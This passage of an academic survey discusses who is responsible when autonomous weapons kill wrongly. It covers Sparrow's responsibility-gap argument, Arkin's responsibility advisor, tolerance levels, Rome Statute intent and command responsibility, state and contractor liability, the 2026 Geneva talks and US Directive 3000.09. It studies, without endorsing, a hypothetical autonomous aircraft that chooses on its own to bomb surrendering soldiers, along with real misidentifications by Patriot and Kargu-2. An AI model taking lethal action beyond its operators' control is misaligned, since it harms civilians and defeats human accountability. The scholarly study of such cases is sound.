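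This argument matters only if somebody has to be responsible for deaths in war, and Sparrow gives two reasons to think so. The first is respect for the enemy. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. This resembles Darwall's idea that people have the standing to demand an explanation, and it protects a foreign villager as much as a citizen. The second reason is that the laws of war apply to people. If investigators could not identify who had broken them, prosecutions would be pointless, and he expects that armies would fight much worse wars. He makes an exception for accidents, but he rules out any weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for its victims. He thinks this lack of responsibility is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel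 mines.

The manager of a US Army robotics programme assured Sparrow that the project would require a person to approve every attack. Sparrow agreed that such a rule would work in the short to medium term, but he predicted that it would not last. Combat was becoming too fast for human reactions, and an enemy could jam or destroy the links between a weapon and its operator. Once one country had weapons that worked without supervision, others would have a strong incentive to copy it. He added that even while the rule lasted, it might not settle who was responsible, because a pilot who fires when an AI display marks an object as hostile is relying on a judgement he did not make.

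### Machines that obey and keep records

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers actually do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. He also thought robots could avoid the scenario fulfilment that navy specialists had suspected in the *Vincennes* crew.

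Arkin's most relevant evidence is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, in which 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines would not commit to reporting a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. A robot working beside them could record and report such acts. If it did, more people might have to answer for wrongful killings, including killings by human soldiers.

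The earlier shootdowns support only part of this. Investigators learned from the *Vincennes* data tapes that the airliner had been climbing, but no one lost a job over the shootdown. The Patriot software had no fear or anger, yet it misidentified a friendly jet as a missile. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, objected that people can use technical records to trace causes but not to settle who deserves blame. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, replied that Arkin had underestimated how hard it is to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, or to judge how many civilian deaths a target could justify. He conceded that these problems might be manageable in restricted settings, but still favoured a ban because he thought using the weapons failed to respect the enemy's humanity.

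A weapon that obeys the law more often than soldiers do could still bomb a surrendering column, so greater accuracy does not answer Sparrow's question about whom to charge. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) tried to answer it with software called a responsibility advisor. Before a mission, the operator reads and confirms each rule that could oblige the weapon to fire, then types his name to accept responsibility. Overriding a rule that forbids an attack takes two people, and the system sends a record of the override to military lawyers. To meet Matthias's objection, Arkin and colleagues kept the ethical rules in a form that people can read and did not let the system change them by learning during a mission.

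This would make it harder for an operator to plead that he did not know the rules. But a readable rule against shooting people who surrender helps only if the weapon can recognise a surrender, and Arkin listed telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. It is also not obvious that a typed name can make someone blameworthy for an outcome he could not control, and the signature might only select a scapegoat in advance. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can become responsible for harm by an AI system simply by saying that they are.

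Arkin and colleagues reported only one small test, in which an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios and the software displayed the right rules. They had not yet tested whether the warnings changed anyone's decision. A year later, Arkin still listed the clear assignment of responsibility as an unsolved problem.

### Bridges, drugs and permitted mistakes

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue against the comparison with child soldiers. They agree that children can create a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered James Bulger, a toddler, in England. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But children who fight in an army are there because adults armed them. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them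 fight, is plainly responsible for the people they killed, and so are his lieutenants. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it, such as by handing a learner driver the keys and letting her drive off alone. Simpson and Müller think the same is true of anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous weapon.

For simpler machines, they assign responsibility as engineers do. A system's tolerance level is how reliable it ought to be, given its value, the cost of making it safer, and who would suffer if it failed. Suppose a bridge should carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck across it, the driver is to blame. But if the worst rain in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, there may be nobody to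 blame, because the money needed to strengthen it against such rare floods could do more good elsewhere.

With drugs, a single failure may not show whether anyone did wrong. Suppose an anti-malarial drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets this standard, so regulators have to count cases among everyone who took it. If the drug does meet the standard, the company is still responsible for selling a product it knew could do harm, and it may owe compensation. But it is not blameworthy, because it did everything morality required.

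A weapon could also have a tolerance level. Simpson and Müller give the example of a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Governments would have to set the standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Nobody would be to blame for the remaining mistakes, which they call failures outside the tolerance level. They accept that this is a gap in blameworthiness and think it is sometimes permissible.

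Simpson and Müller sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban," and they set two conditions. The weapons must put the enemy's non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare this to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger to the villagers below, but the villagers are better off if they are now less likely to drown. The lower risk strengthens the position of villagers who, on Scanlon's test, might object to a ban.

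A policy can lower the total risk and still be unfair. Simpson and Müller discuss a population of 20 million in which everyone has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but makes the risk five times as high for a million people. Simpson and Müller find the second policy objectionable, and argue that robots would be different because they would make both non-combatants and soldiers safer. But non-combatants would be safer only on average. A weapon that often mistook metal tubes for rifles could make most villagers safer while putting plumbers in more danger.

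Measuring performance by averages also limits what bereaved families can find out. Suppose that weapons with a tolerance level of one in 100 attack 1,000 combatants and 14 non-combatants. The standard allows for about 10. But if 10 is the true average and the mistakes are independent, chance alone will produce 14 or more about 14% of the time, so investigators could not be confident that anyone had broken the standard. Even if they were, no family could learn whether its own relative was one of the extra four. The government could explain why it had licensed the weapon, but that is much less than Sparrow thinks relatives are owed.

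Tolerance levels also depend on somebody enforcing them. Unlike bridge inspectors, who work for the people who cross the bridge, the officials who license a weapon work for the state that will use it on foreigners. The Patriot case is discouraging because nobody faced discipline, even though tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft and the developers had not fully fixed it. Under Simpson and Müller's scheme, that failure could well have been grounds for blaming someone.

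They reply to Sparrow's point about respect by predicting that people will get used to robots, as they did to artillery and self-checkout machines, and stop feeling that death by robot is a special insult. That may happen, but someone who believes the erosion claim could accept the prediction and regard that change as the harm.

### Where the argument fails

How well the argument works depends on how autonomous the weapon is. If the weapon is merely unpredictable, the commander is responsible, and Sparrow agrees. In 2016 Sparrow wrote that questions about responsibility begin to arise only towards the upper end of a range that runs from landmines to machines with human-like minds. Matthias would find gaps in responsibility lower in that range, but only because he thinks foreseeing a risk is not enough to make someone responsible.

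If the weapon has aims of its own, Simpson and Müller's reply works whenever the commander had reason to expect trouble, as Kony clearly did. But suppose a nearly autonomous weapon had spared every surrendering soldier in years of realistic tests. A commander who then used it would have more in common with the parents in the Bulger case than with Kony. A responsibility gap could therefore open precisely when an army had been careful. Michael Robillard would deny that a machine can be in this position, since, as Oimann reports, he holds that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a socially constructed institution.

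The premise that someone must be responsible for every death is also weaker than it looks, because Sparrow excuses accidents. If a weapon rarely killed the wrong people, and its commander was responsible for everyone else it killed, someone would usually be responsible for the deaths it caused. But Sparrow's reasoning about control implies that the commander would not be responsible even for lawful killings if the machine really chose its targets. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the machine's choices displace the commander's.

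Even then, a board could question the commander and the officials who had licensed the weapon. But it might find no explanation of why the weapon bombed that column, and no one who deserved punishment. Philosophers disagree about how much this would matter. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne reports Peter Königs's view that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but that these need not be a problem. Champagne replies that the idea of a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no sense.

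Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 raised his problem, and those Oimann described in 2023 do not clearly raise it either. Israel's Harop searches an area for targets that meet certain criteria, and South Korea's SGR-A1 gun guards a fixed zone on the border with the North. The Kargu-2, a drone that classifies objects by machine learning, comes closest to Sparrow's aircraft. A UN panel reported that it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. If so, Sparrow was right that human approval would not last everywhere. But retreating soldiers, unlike surrendering ones, are usually lawful targets, and a drone that misclassifies someone has made a mistake, which Sparrow's aircraft did not.

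AI agents may narrow the difference, since a weapon directed by an agent that could make and revise its own plans would be closer to the surrendering-soldiers case than the Kargu-2 is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents, on the ground that neither their users nor their developers completely control what they do. For decision-support systems, Sparrow's remark about the pilot and the AI display is more useful than his main example. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in much the same position as that pilot, because they decided to fire but relied on software to identify their targets.

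## Legal answers: commanders, states and manufacturers, from 2012

In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School criticised fully autonomous weapons in a report, *Losing Humanity*. Military lawyers replied that existing law could deal with such weapons. In 2015 the two organisations published a detailed report on accountability. *Mind the Gap* argued that nobody would answer in court for many of the deaths these weapons would cause.

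To see where the two sides disagree, suppose that the commander from the earlier example sends an autonomous weapon over a district to destroy weapons stores. It bombs an ordinary house and kills the nine people inside. The commander knew that the weapon had picked a wrong building in 2% of its test attacks. The attack was unlawful because the laws of war required him to do everything feasible to make sure he was attacking military targets, and he did not bother to use an available surveillance drone that could have shown him families living in the district.

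### Proving intent

A war-crimes prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have taken that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough.

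The obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The commander would be guilty if he had wanted to kill the family, even though the weapon was autonomous. But he wanted to destroy a weapons store, and a 2% chance of error is far from virtual certainty. Human Rights Watch argues that most prosecutions would fail because a commander is directly responsible only if he deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. It also expects problems with evidence, since the operator and the programmers could blame each other.

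If the air force launches 300 such attacks and the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one wrong building is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. The general who planned the campaign could be virtually certain that the weapon would make such a mistake. But prosecutors charge people over particular attacks, and the chance of error in each was still 2%. They would have to persuade judges that accepting an error rate amounts to directing an attack at civilians, which would greatly broaden the offence.

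Some courts have applied a lower standard. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, and held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard the commander might face a real risk of conviction, because he knew about the errors and chose not to look.

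Human Rights Watch contrasts the weapon with a human soldier, whom a court can try even when his superiors knew nothing. The contrast holds for a soldier who murders prisoners, but not for one who makes an honest mistake. If a pilot had honestly taken the house for a weapons store, she would have lacked intent too, and Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a mistake of fact that negates intent. Replacing her with a machine would therefore not have prevented a conviction. It would in a case like Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, because a pilot who knowingly bombed them would be guilty.

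Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that missing accountability for mistakes is not inevitable, though that comparison could suggest it is. Bo also rejects the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. States could make reckless or negligent targeting a crime for both pilots and commanders.

### Answering for a subordinate that cannot commit a crime

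Command responsibility is the legal rule that superiors can be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to show that forces under a commander's effective control committed a crime, that he knew or should have known about it, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish it.

A prosecutor cannot hold a commander responsible by treating the weapon as his subordinate, because a machine has no guilty mind and so commits no crime for him to answer for. Human Rights Watch adds that nobody can punish a machine, and that a commander may be unable to stop one that acts too fast or has lost its radio link. If the prosecutor treats the weapon as equipment instead, the commander is the subordinate, and his general answers for him only if the commander committed a crime. The prosecutor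 must then prove that the commander had the mental state Article 30 requires.

The requirement of knowledge may be easier to meet than Human Rights Watch suggests. The group relies on earlier tribunals, which did not convict commanders for failing to seek information unless something had already alarmed them. It therefore expects that a weapon could kill unlawfully several times before anyone had a duty to act. But Article 28 sets a lower standard for military commanders, who can be guilty if they "should have known". Human Rights Watch also asks whether one robot's error would put a commander on notice about every robot of that model. It probably should, because copies of the same software are likely to share a fault, whereas one soldier's crime is weak evidence about the rest of the unit.

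None of this supplies the missing crime, and the rule is hard to apply even when the subordinates are human. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba over murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, mainly because they thought the trial court had misjudged what he could have done from another country to stop his troops.

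### Claims against the state

A state can be responsible without anyone having a guilty mind. The claimant has to show that the state broke an obligation and that the conduct was the state's own. The second is easy to show, because a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes each party to a war responsible for everything its armed forces do. Even Human Rights Watch accepts that holding the state responsible would be relatively easy. In the imaginary case, the breach is also easy to prove, because the commander skipped a feasible check. If he had used the surveillance drone and still been misled, the government could argue that the deaths were a lawful mistake.

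The main difficulty is finding a court. Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, and both sides must have accepted its jurisdiction. If the relatives sue in their own country, the foreign government can usually claim immunity. In 2012 the International Court ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian citizens sue over Nazi war crimes. The relatives therefore need their own government to take up the claim, as Iran did over Flight 655. If their government wins, the other state pays from its treasury, but nobody has to establish which officer failed to look.

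Victims could also sue in the country that sent the weapon. Human Rights Watch examined American law because it is unusually favourable to people who sue. The US government has agreed to be sued for many wrongs, but not over policy choices, combat activities or events abroad, and any of these exceptions could defeat the claim. The combat exception blocked a lawsuit by the families of the Iran Air passengers. In Britain, the Supreme Court has allowed families of soldiers killed in Iraq to sue the government, but said the defence ministry would remain immune for high-level policy and for decisions made in the heat of battle.

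### Claims against the manufacturer

American courts protect a military contractor if the government approved precise specifications for the weapon, the weapon met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about. Contractors can also share the government's immunity for combat. The 2% error rate helps to show that the commander knew the risk, but it can hurt the relatives' case against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer reported the rate to the air force, it has done much of what it needs to do to escape liability.

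Even without these immunities, the relatives would have to prove a defect. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect because sound brakes do not fail. It cannot infer one from a civilian's death, since the laws of war allow some civilian deaths and the weapon may have worked as its makers intended. The relatives could instead argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous, but they would need expensive experts to describe a safer alternative, and there may be few similar weapons for comparison. The government can also withhold the technical evidence as a state secret, as it did when the widow of the pilot killed by Patriot missiles sued.

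Human Rights Watch considered a scheme that would pay victims without proof of fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. It doubted that many governments would agree, and thought that such payments would not condemn anyone or deter much. The last point counts against treating compensation as accountability, but it is a weak reason to refuse a victim's family money.

### The case for existing law

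Schmitt (2013), an American specialist in the laws of war, opened *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* with Seneca's line that a sword is only "a tool in the killer's hands". He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully. He held that people who program or deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for how they use it. The imaginary killing is an unlawful use, because the commander could have prevented it by looking first.

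Dunlap (2016), in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, replied to *Mind the Gap*, in which Human Rights Watch had complained that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability". Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, said that nobody could guarantee accountability, but that there were enough legal tools to impose it when appropriate. He has a point about the standard, since no one went to prison over Iran Air 655 or the Patriot shootdowns. An autonomous weapon that left everyone unpunished would be no worse in that respect.

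The American military offence of dereliction of duty, which can rest on simple neglect, fits the imaginary case. The prosecutor would have to show that the commander had a specific duty and failed to perform it, but not that he wanted to hurt anybody. Major Schmidt was reprimanded for this offence over the Canadian deaths. The gap that Human Rights Watch found is therefore mostly in the law of war crimes and in civil claims. The military can discipline a careless commander, but his own service decides whether to charge him and may treat nine deaths as a lapse in procedure.

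The British government also maintains that there is "no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law, the laws of war). *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a discussion tool for British defence projects, quotes this position and explains responsibility using the ethicist Deane Baker's comparison between weapons and dogs. If a dog unexpectedly attacks someone, people hold the owner or handler accountable, even though it acted by itself. If a neighbour asks you to look after his dog but doesn't mention that it hates postmen, he shares the blame when it attacks one. Likewise, a manufacturer that hid a weapon's faults would share responsibility with the commander.

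The comparison with dog law is less reassuring than it first seems. In Britain, the owner of a dog that injures someone while dangerously out of control can be guilty of a crime without intending any harm. But Parliament had to create that offence in the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, and the Rome Statute has no equivalent for weapons. The Act also exempts dogs that police officers or others in the service of the Crown are using for a lawful purpose. The comparison supports the British view that people should answer for what they set loose, but it also shows why a legislature may need to write a new rule to hold them responsible.

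### Three proposals for repair

In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed such a rule for states in *War Torts*. She sets aside the "easy cases", in which a commander orders an improper use of the weapon or knows of a war crime and does nothing. In the hard case, nobody acts intentionally or recklessly, but the weapon does something that seriously violates the laws of war. She argues that the state should then be liable for a war tort, a tort being a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. She compares the new weapons to the industrial machinery that led courts to develop modern accident law.

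If states accepted her proposal, the relatives would not have to prove that any individual had committed a crime. The incentives would be better than in the earlier example of five careless contributors, because one body would bear the whole cost of their mistakes. But that cost might be too small to influence a large state. The settlement over Iran Air 655 was small for a government that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defence. States would also have to agree to a forum that could order them to pay. The proposal deliberately leaves individual blame to criminal law, so the family could receive compensation without learning who had skipped the check.

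In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed, a theologian at the University of Exeter, wants to connect violations involving lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to someone who can answer for them. She describes three kinds of accountability and how each can fail. People may be unable to answer for their own acts when a weapon adapts during use. Investigators and courts may have little to base their findings on, partly because most states lack proper procedures for reviewing new weapons. Governments may prefer loose rules that leave them free to compete. Where these fail, Reed would *impute* accountability, which means attributing a violation to a person or organisation that did not directly commit it.

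Her proposal states what is needed but does not specify who would do the imputing or by what test, and she admits that a credible mechanism would be hard to achieve. The test matters because it can be fair to hold an official responsible for the nine deaths if his job was to make sure that someone checked for civilians. If he had no such duty, he would be the scapegoat that Sparrow feared.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, focuses on weapons that lose contact with their operators. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link over enemy territory, leaving the software to find a target alone. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three Ukrainian civilians. In such cases, human control can consist only of what people did before launch. They may have chosen a category of target, such as fuel tanks, without seeing the specific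 target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a prosecutor would be unlikely to succeed under Article 30, which he reads as requiring intent tied to a specific attack. Investigators may also be unable to find out what the drone detected, whereas the data tapes from the *Vincennes* survived.

He proposes enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. But losing contact does not always excuse the commander. A commander who knows that the enemy jams radio signals in the area knows at launch that he will probably be unable to correct a mistake. A law against recklessly launching such a weapon would let prosecutors examine that decision without establishing what the drone detected later.

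### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles from a group of government experts. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Hardly anyone disagrees with this principle, which rules out blaming the weapon for the nine deaths but doesn't settle whether to blame the commander, his general or the people who bought the weapon.

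GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, went further. Under it, states "must ensure individual accountability", including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and must have effective ways of investigating and reporting possible violations. They should also give personnel training, guidance and controls they can understand. The draft's measures on human control included limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks. They also included a requirement that the system should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. This would exclude many of the machines that worried Matthias. However, all these duties fell on states, and each state could choose which officer would set the limits and answer for them.

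The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their Dutch chair presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, and said that it covered human judgement and control as well as responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Human Rights Watch was similarly disappointed but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the report assigns no responsibility to technology companies.

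The final definition of the weapons may also make it harder to tell who is in charge of one. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. The December draft had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a military network one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and whichever weapon is available may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Several units could then supply parts of the same autonomous weapon without any of their commanders controlling the whole.

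The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and allow others only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it, which is much less likely with a tank.

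The proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording also used in the Ottawa Convention on mines. It could help accountability in the same way. If a state made it a crime to launch such a weapon, a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person launched it, but not that the person foresaw whom it would kill. In the imaginary case, the rule on military objects would have a similar effect. A house that someone may be using to store weapons is not military by nature, so sending the weapon to look for one would already be a violation.

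Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. At the review conference in November, most governments favoured a binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus. On 21 November its 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

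The decision left open whether the instrument will be binding. The conference president said the talks should establish which weapons states can forbid under the laws of war and which they can regulate. Even a binding treaty might do little for the family if it only required states to ensure accountability, because the government that launched the weapon would also choose whom to investigate.

### Who has to sign

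The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023. Tech for Humanity's *Automating Death* (2025) notes that the United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but the directive requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The 2023 version of the directive requires senior approval for most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It lists the offices that must approve, including the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An investigator with access to the files could therefore find out who had accepted a weapon with a 2% error rate. However, some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Approving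 a type of weapon is also a separate decision from sending it over a particular district.

For that decision, the directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to use "appropriate care" and obey the laws of war. A US-led political declaration on military AI contains a similar phrase. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* suggests that such care means deciding consciously in each situation, based on how the system works, the user's training, and what the user knows about the target and its surroundings. An American commander who did not fly his surveillance drone would have trouble meeting that standard, and a court-martial could try him for neglecting his duty.

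This combination comes closer than any other rules in place or under discussion to making an identifiable person answer for the nine deaths. Under the directive, an investigator knows whose approval to look for, and military law makes neglect punishable. But the directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and it gives the relatives no right to see the approvals or demand a trial. The Geneva texts would apply more widely, but so far they mostly state that someone is responsible and leave each government to decide who. A treaty could partly fix this by requiring a particular officer to approve each mission's limits, record the reasons, and face prosecution for approving them recklessly.

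## The reply that rules and institutions are human decisions, from 2013

Under the Geneva drafts, governments must make sure that somebody answers for an autonomous weapon, but each can choose who. Some philosophers think there is always somebody who can answer for it, because the decision stays with the people who wrote the weapon's rules, tested it, bought it and switched it on. These philosophers reject the fourth premise of the case against delegation, that handing the decision to an algorithm removes the human who could answer for it.

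### An office building in software

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argued that the weapon in Sparrow's example makes no sense. The weapon is an aircraft that genuinely decides to bomb surrendering soldiers but is not responsible for that decision. Robillard thinks nothing can genuinely make a decision without being responsible for it. In his view, the aircraft is either a genuine agent or a "socially-constructed institution that has been physically instantiated".

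If the software is an agent, it can respond to moral reasons and is responsible for the bombing as a pilot would be. It may also have rights, and people could then wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight their wars. If it is an institution, the people behind it are responsible. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, a shorter version of the argument, Robillard compares the software to an office building full of workers. Suppose a headquarters puts a house on its target list whenever one clerk finds the satellite images suspicious and another finds the phone records suspicious. If programmers put the same procedure into software, Robillard would see no moral difference, since people devised the procedure either way.

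Each contributor is then responsible to the extent that they knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. The commander who knew about the 2% error rate and left his surveillance drone on the ground is responsible for the deaths of the family of nine. If nobody could have foreseen a death, it was an accident, and Robillard finds the lack of a culprit no more troubling than it is when ordinary equipment fails.

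He also worries about people believing in responsibility gaps. Engineers and officers who think a machine's choices are separate from their own have less reason to ask what they did wrong. This is close to the erosion claim, except that the philosophers' theory causes damage as well as the weapon.

The choice between agent and institution may be less clear-cut than Robillard suggests. He says that an autonomous weapon would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy, which implies that a slightly autonomous machine could deserve a little of the blame. That would leave a small gap in accountability, because nobody could make the machine answer for its share. He could close the gap by treating anything short of full agency as no agency, as people do with dogs, and holding the owners fully responsible.

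The comparison to an office building is also less reassuring than it seems. Arendt thought a court could turn the cogs of a bureaucracy back into human beings. A clerk in a targeting office can refuse an order, or testify years later about a doubt. If software replaces 40 clerks, investigators lose 40 possible witnesses, and the programmers who remain may never have heard of the house. One reader replied to Robillard that a responsibility gap could exist in practice even if none exists in principle, because each contributor's link to the death becomes so weak.

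### Sharing responsibility along the chain of command

In 2013 Marcus Schulzke had already suggested how to divide responsibility among these people. Developers would be responsible for whatever resulted from the weapon's design, and civilian and military officials for what they had enabled or failed to restrain. He thought commanders would be about as responsible as they are now, because they can limit a weapon's freedom much as they limit a soldier's, by deciding where each goes and what it attacks. Each person's share of the blame would depend on how much they had contributed, so an investigator would need to be able to reconstruct those contributions.

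Sparrow would object that a machine's own choices displace the commander's. Schieman answers in *The Soldier's Share* with a case in which the subordinate was human and certainly made his own choice. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, Private Steven Green and other American soldiers took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had given him a waiver for his criminal record so that he could enlist. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. He had also written "None other than killing Iraqis" on a form that asked about his interests.

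Schieman blames Green fully, but he also blames Green's superiors, who kept him on duty despite overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted with a weapon. Blaming Green does not reduce anyone else's blame. If officers can share responsibility for a man who disobeyed them, they can surely share it for a machine they sent out knowing its limits. But Schieman thinks a world in which many people are to blame for killings by machines would be more frightening than one in which nobody is.

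The case is convincing because the commander ignored such clear warnings. It does not settle how to judge a case in which a thoroughly tested weapon had given the commander no warning.

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, ties responsibility to military jobs. Suppose a soldier sees a man digging and suspects he is burying a bomb. A drone films the man, analysts study the close-ups, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller regards the killing as a joint action, for which all of them are jointly responsible. Each also has duties that come with the job. For example, an analyst has to reach an independent judgement, and an operator ought to refuse an unlawful order. An army can add duties to these roles, and Miller thinks this creates new moral responsibilities as well as new rules.

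He concludes that unpredictable weapons leave no gap in moral responsibility, even if they leave one in law. Politicians and commanders who deploy such a weapon when they know or should know that it is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers and operators with the same information share that responsibility.

Miller assumes that lethal weapons are morally unacceptable if no human can intervene, but he would accept some that a person can override. His example is a warship facing a large air attack with no civilians nearby, where the system would pause before firing so that the operator could stop it. The captain of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot crews could also have held fire, but they had at most a few minutes to decide, and the army had trained the Patriot crews to trust the software. Someone whose job includes a duty to intervene also needs the time and information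 to do it.

Joint responsibility does not by itself make people careful either. In the earlier example, five contributors each gained 10 by being careless and faced a 4% chance of a punishment worth 100. Suppose the army punished all five whenever it caught one of them. If everyone is careless, the chance of punishment is about 18.5%. A contributor who starts taking care reduces it to about 15.1%, which lowers his expected punishment by 3.4, but he gives up the gain of 10, so he stays careless. Group punishment could still work if the contributors could make one another take care, as a commander can with an analyst in the same room but not with a programmer who left the project years ago.

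### A strike that most of the officers opposed

Robillard admits that an institution's output may not match the intentions of the people in it. This can happen even with only three people and no machine. Suppose three officers must decide whether to bomb a house. Their rules require the strike if the house is a weapons store and no civilians are inside, and forbid it otherwise. They vote on each condition separately.

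| | Is it a weapons store? | Is it empty of civilians? | Should we bomb it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so the air force bombs the house and kills the family, although two of the three officers thought the strike was wrong. B and C can say that they opposed it. A can say that she answered honestly and could not have ordered the strike alone. If there were three conditions and each officer rejected a different one, all three would pass even though every officer opposed the strike.

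*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines responsibility in a way that clears all three officers. Someone is responsible for an outcome only if he could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever the others did. When the officers vote in secret and at the same time, none of them can guarantee this, because the other two can outvote him on both questions. The definition is lenient, since in hindsight any one of them could have prevented the strike by changing a single answer. But he would have had to say something he did not believe, and if all three had read the evidence reasonably, it is hard to see what they did wrong.

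In 2018 Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that any procedure of this kind that avoids both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision. Responsibility is fragmented, roughly, when different people are responsible for different parts of an outcome and nobody is responsible for the whole. For example, B might answer for the finding about weapons and C for the finding about civilians. According to Jiang and Naumov, Braham and van Hees used a different test, based on whether each person took the action most effective in preventing the outcome.

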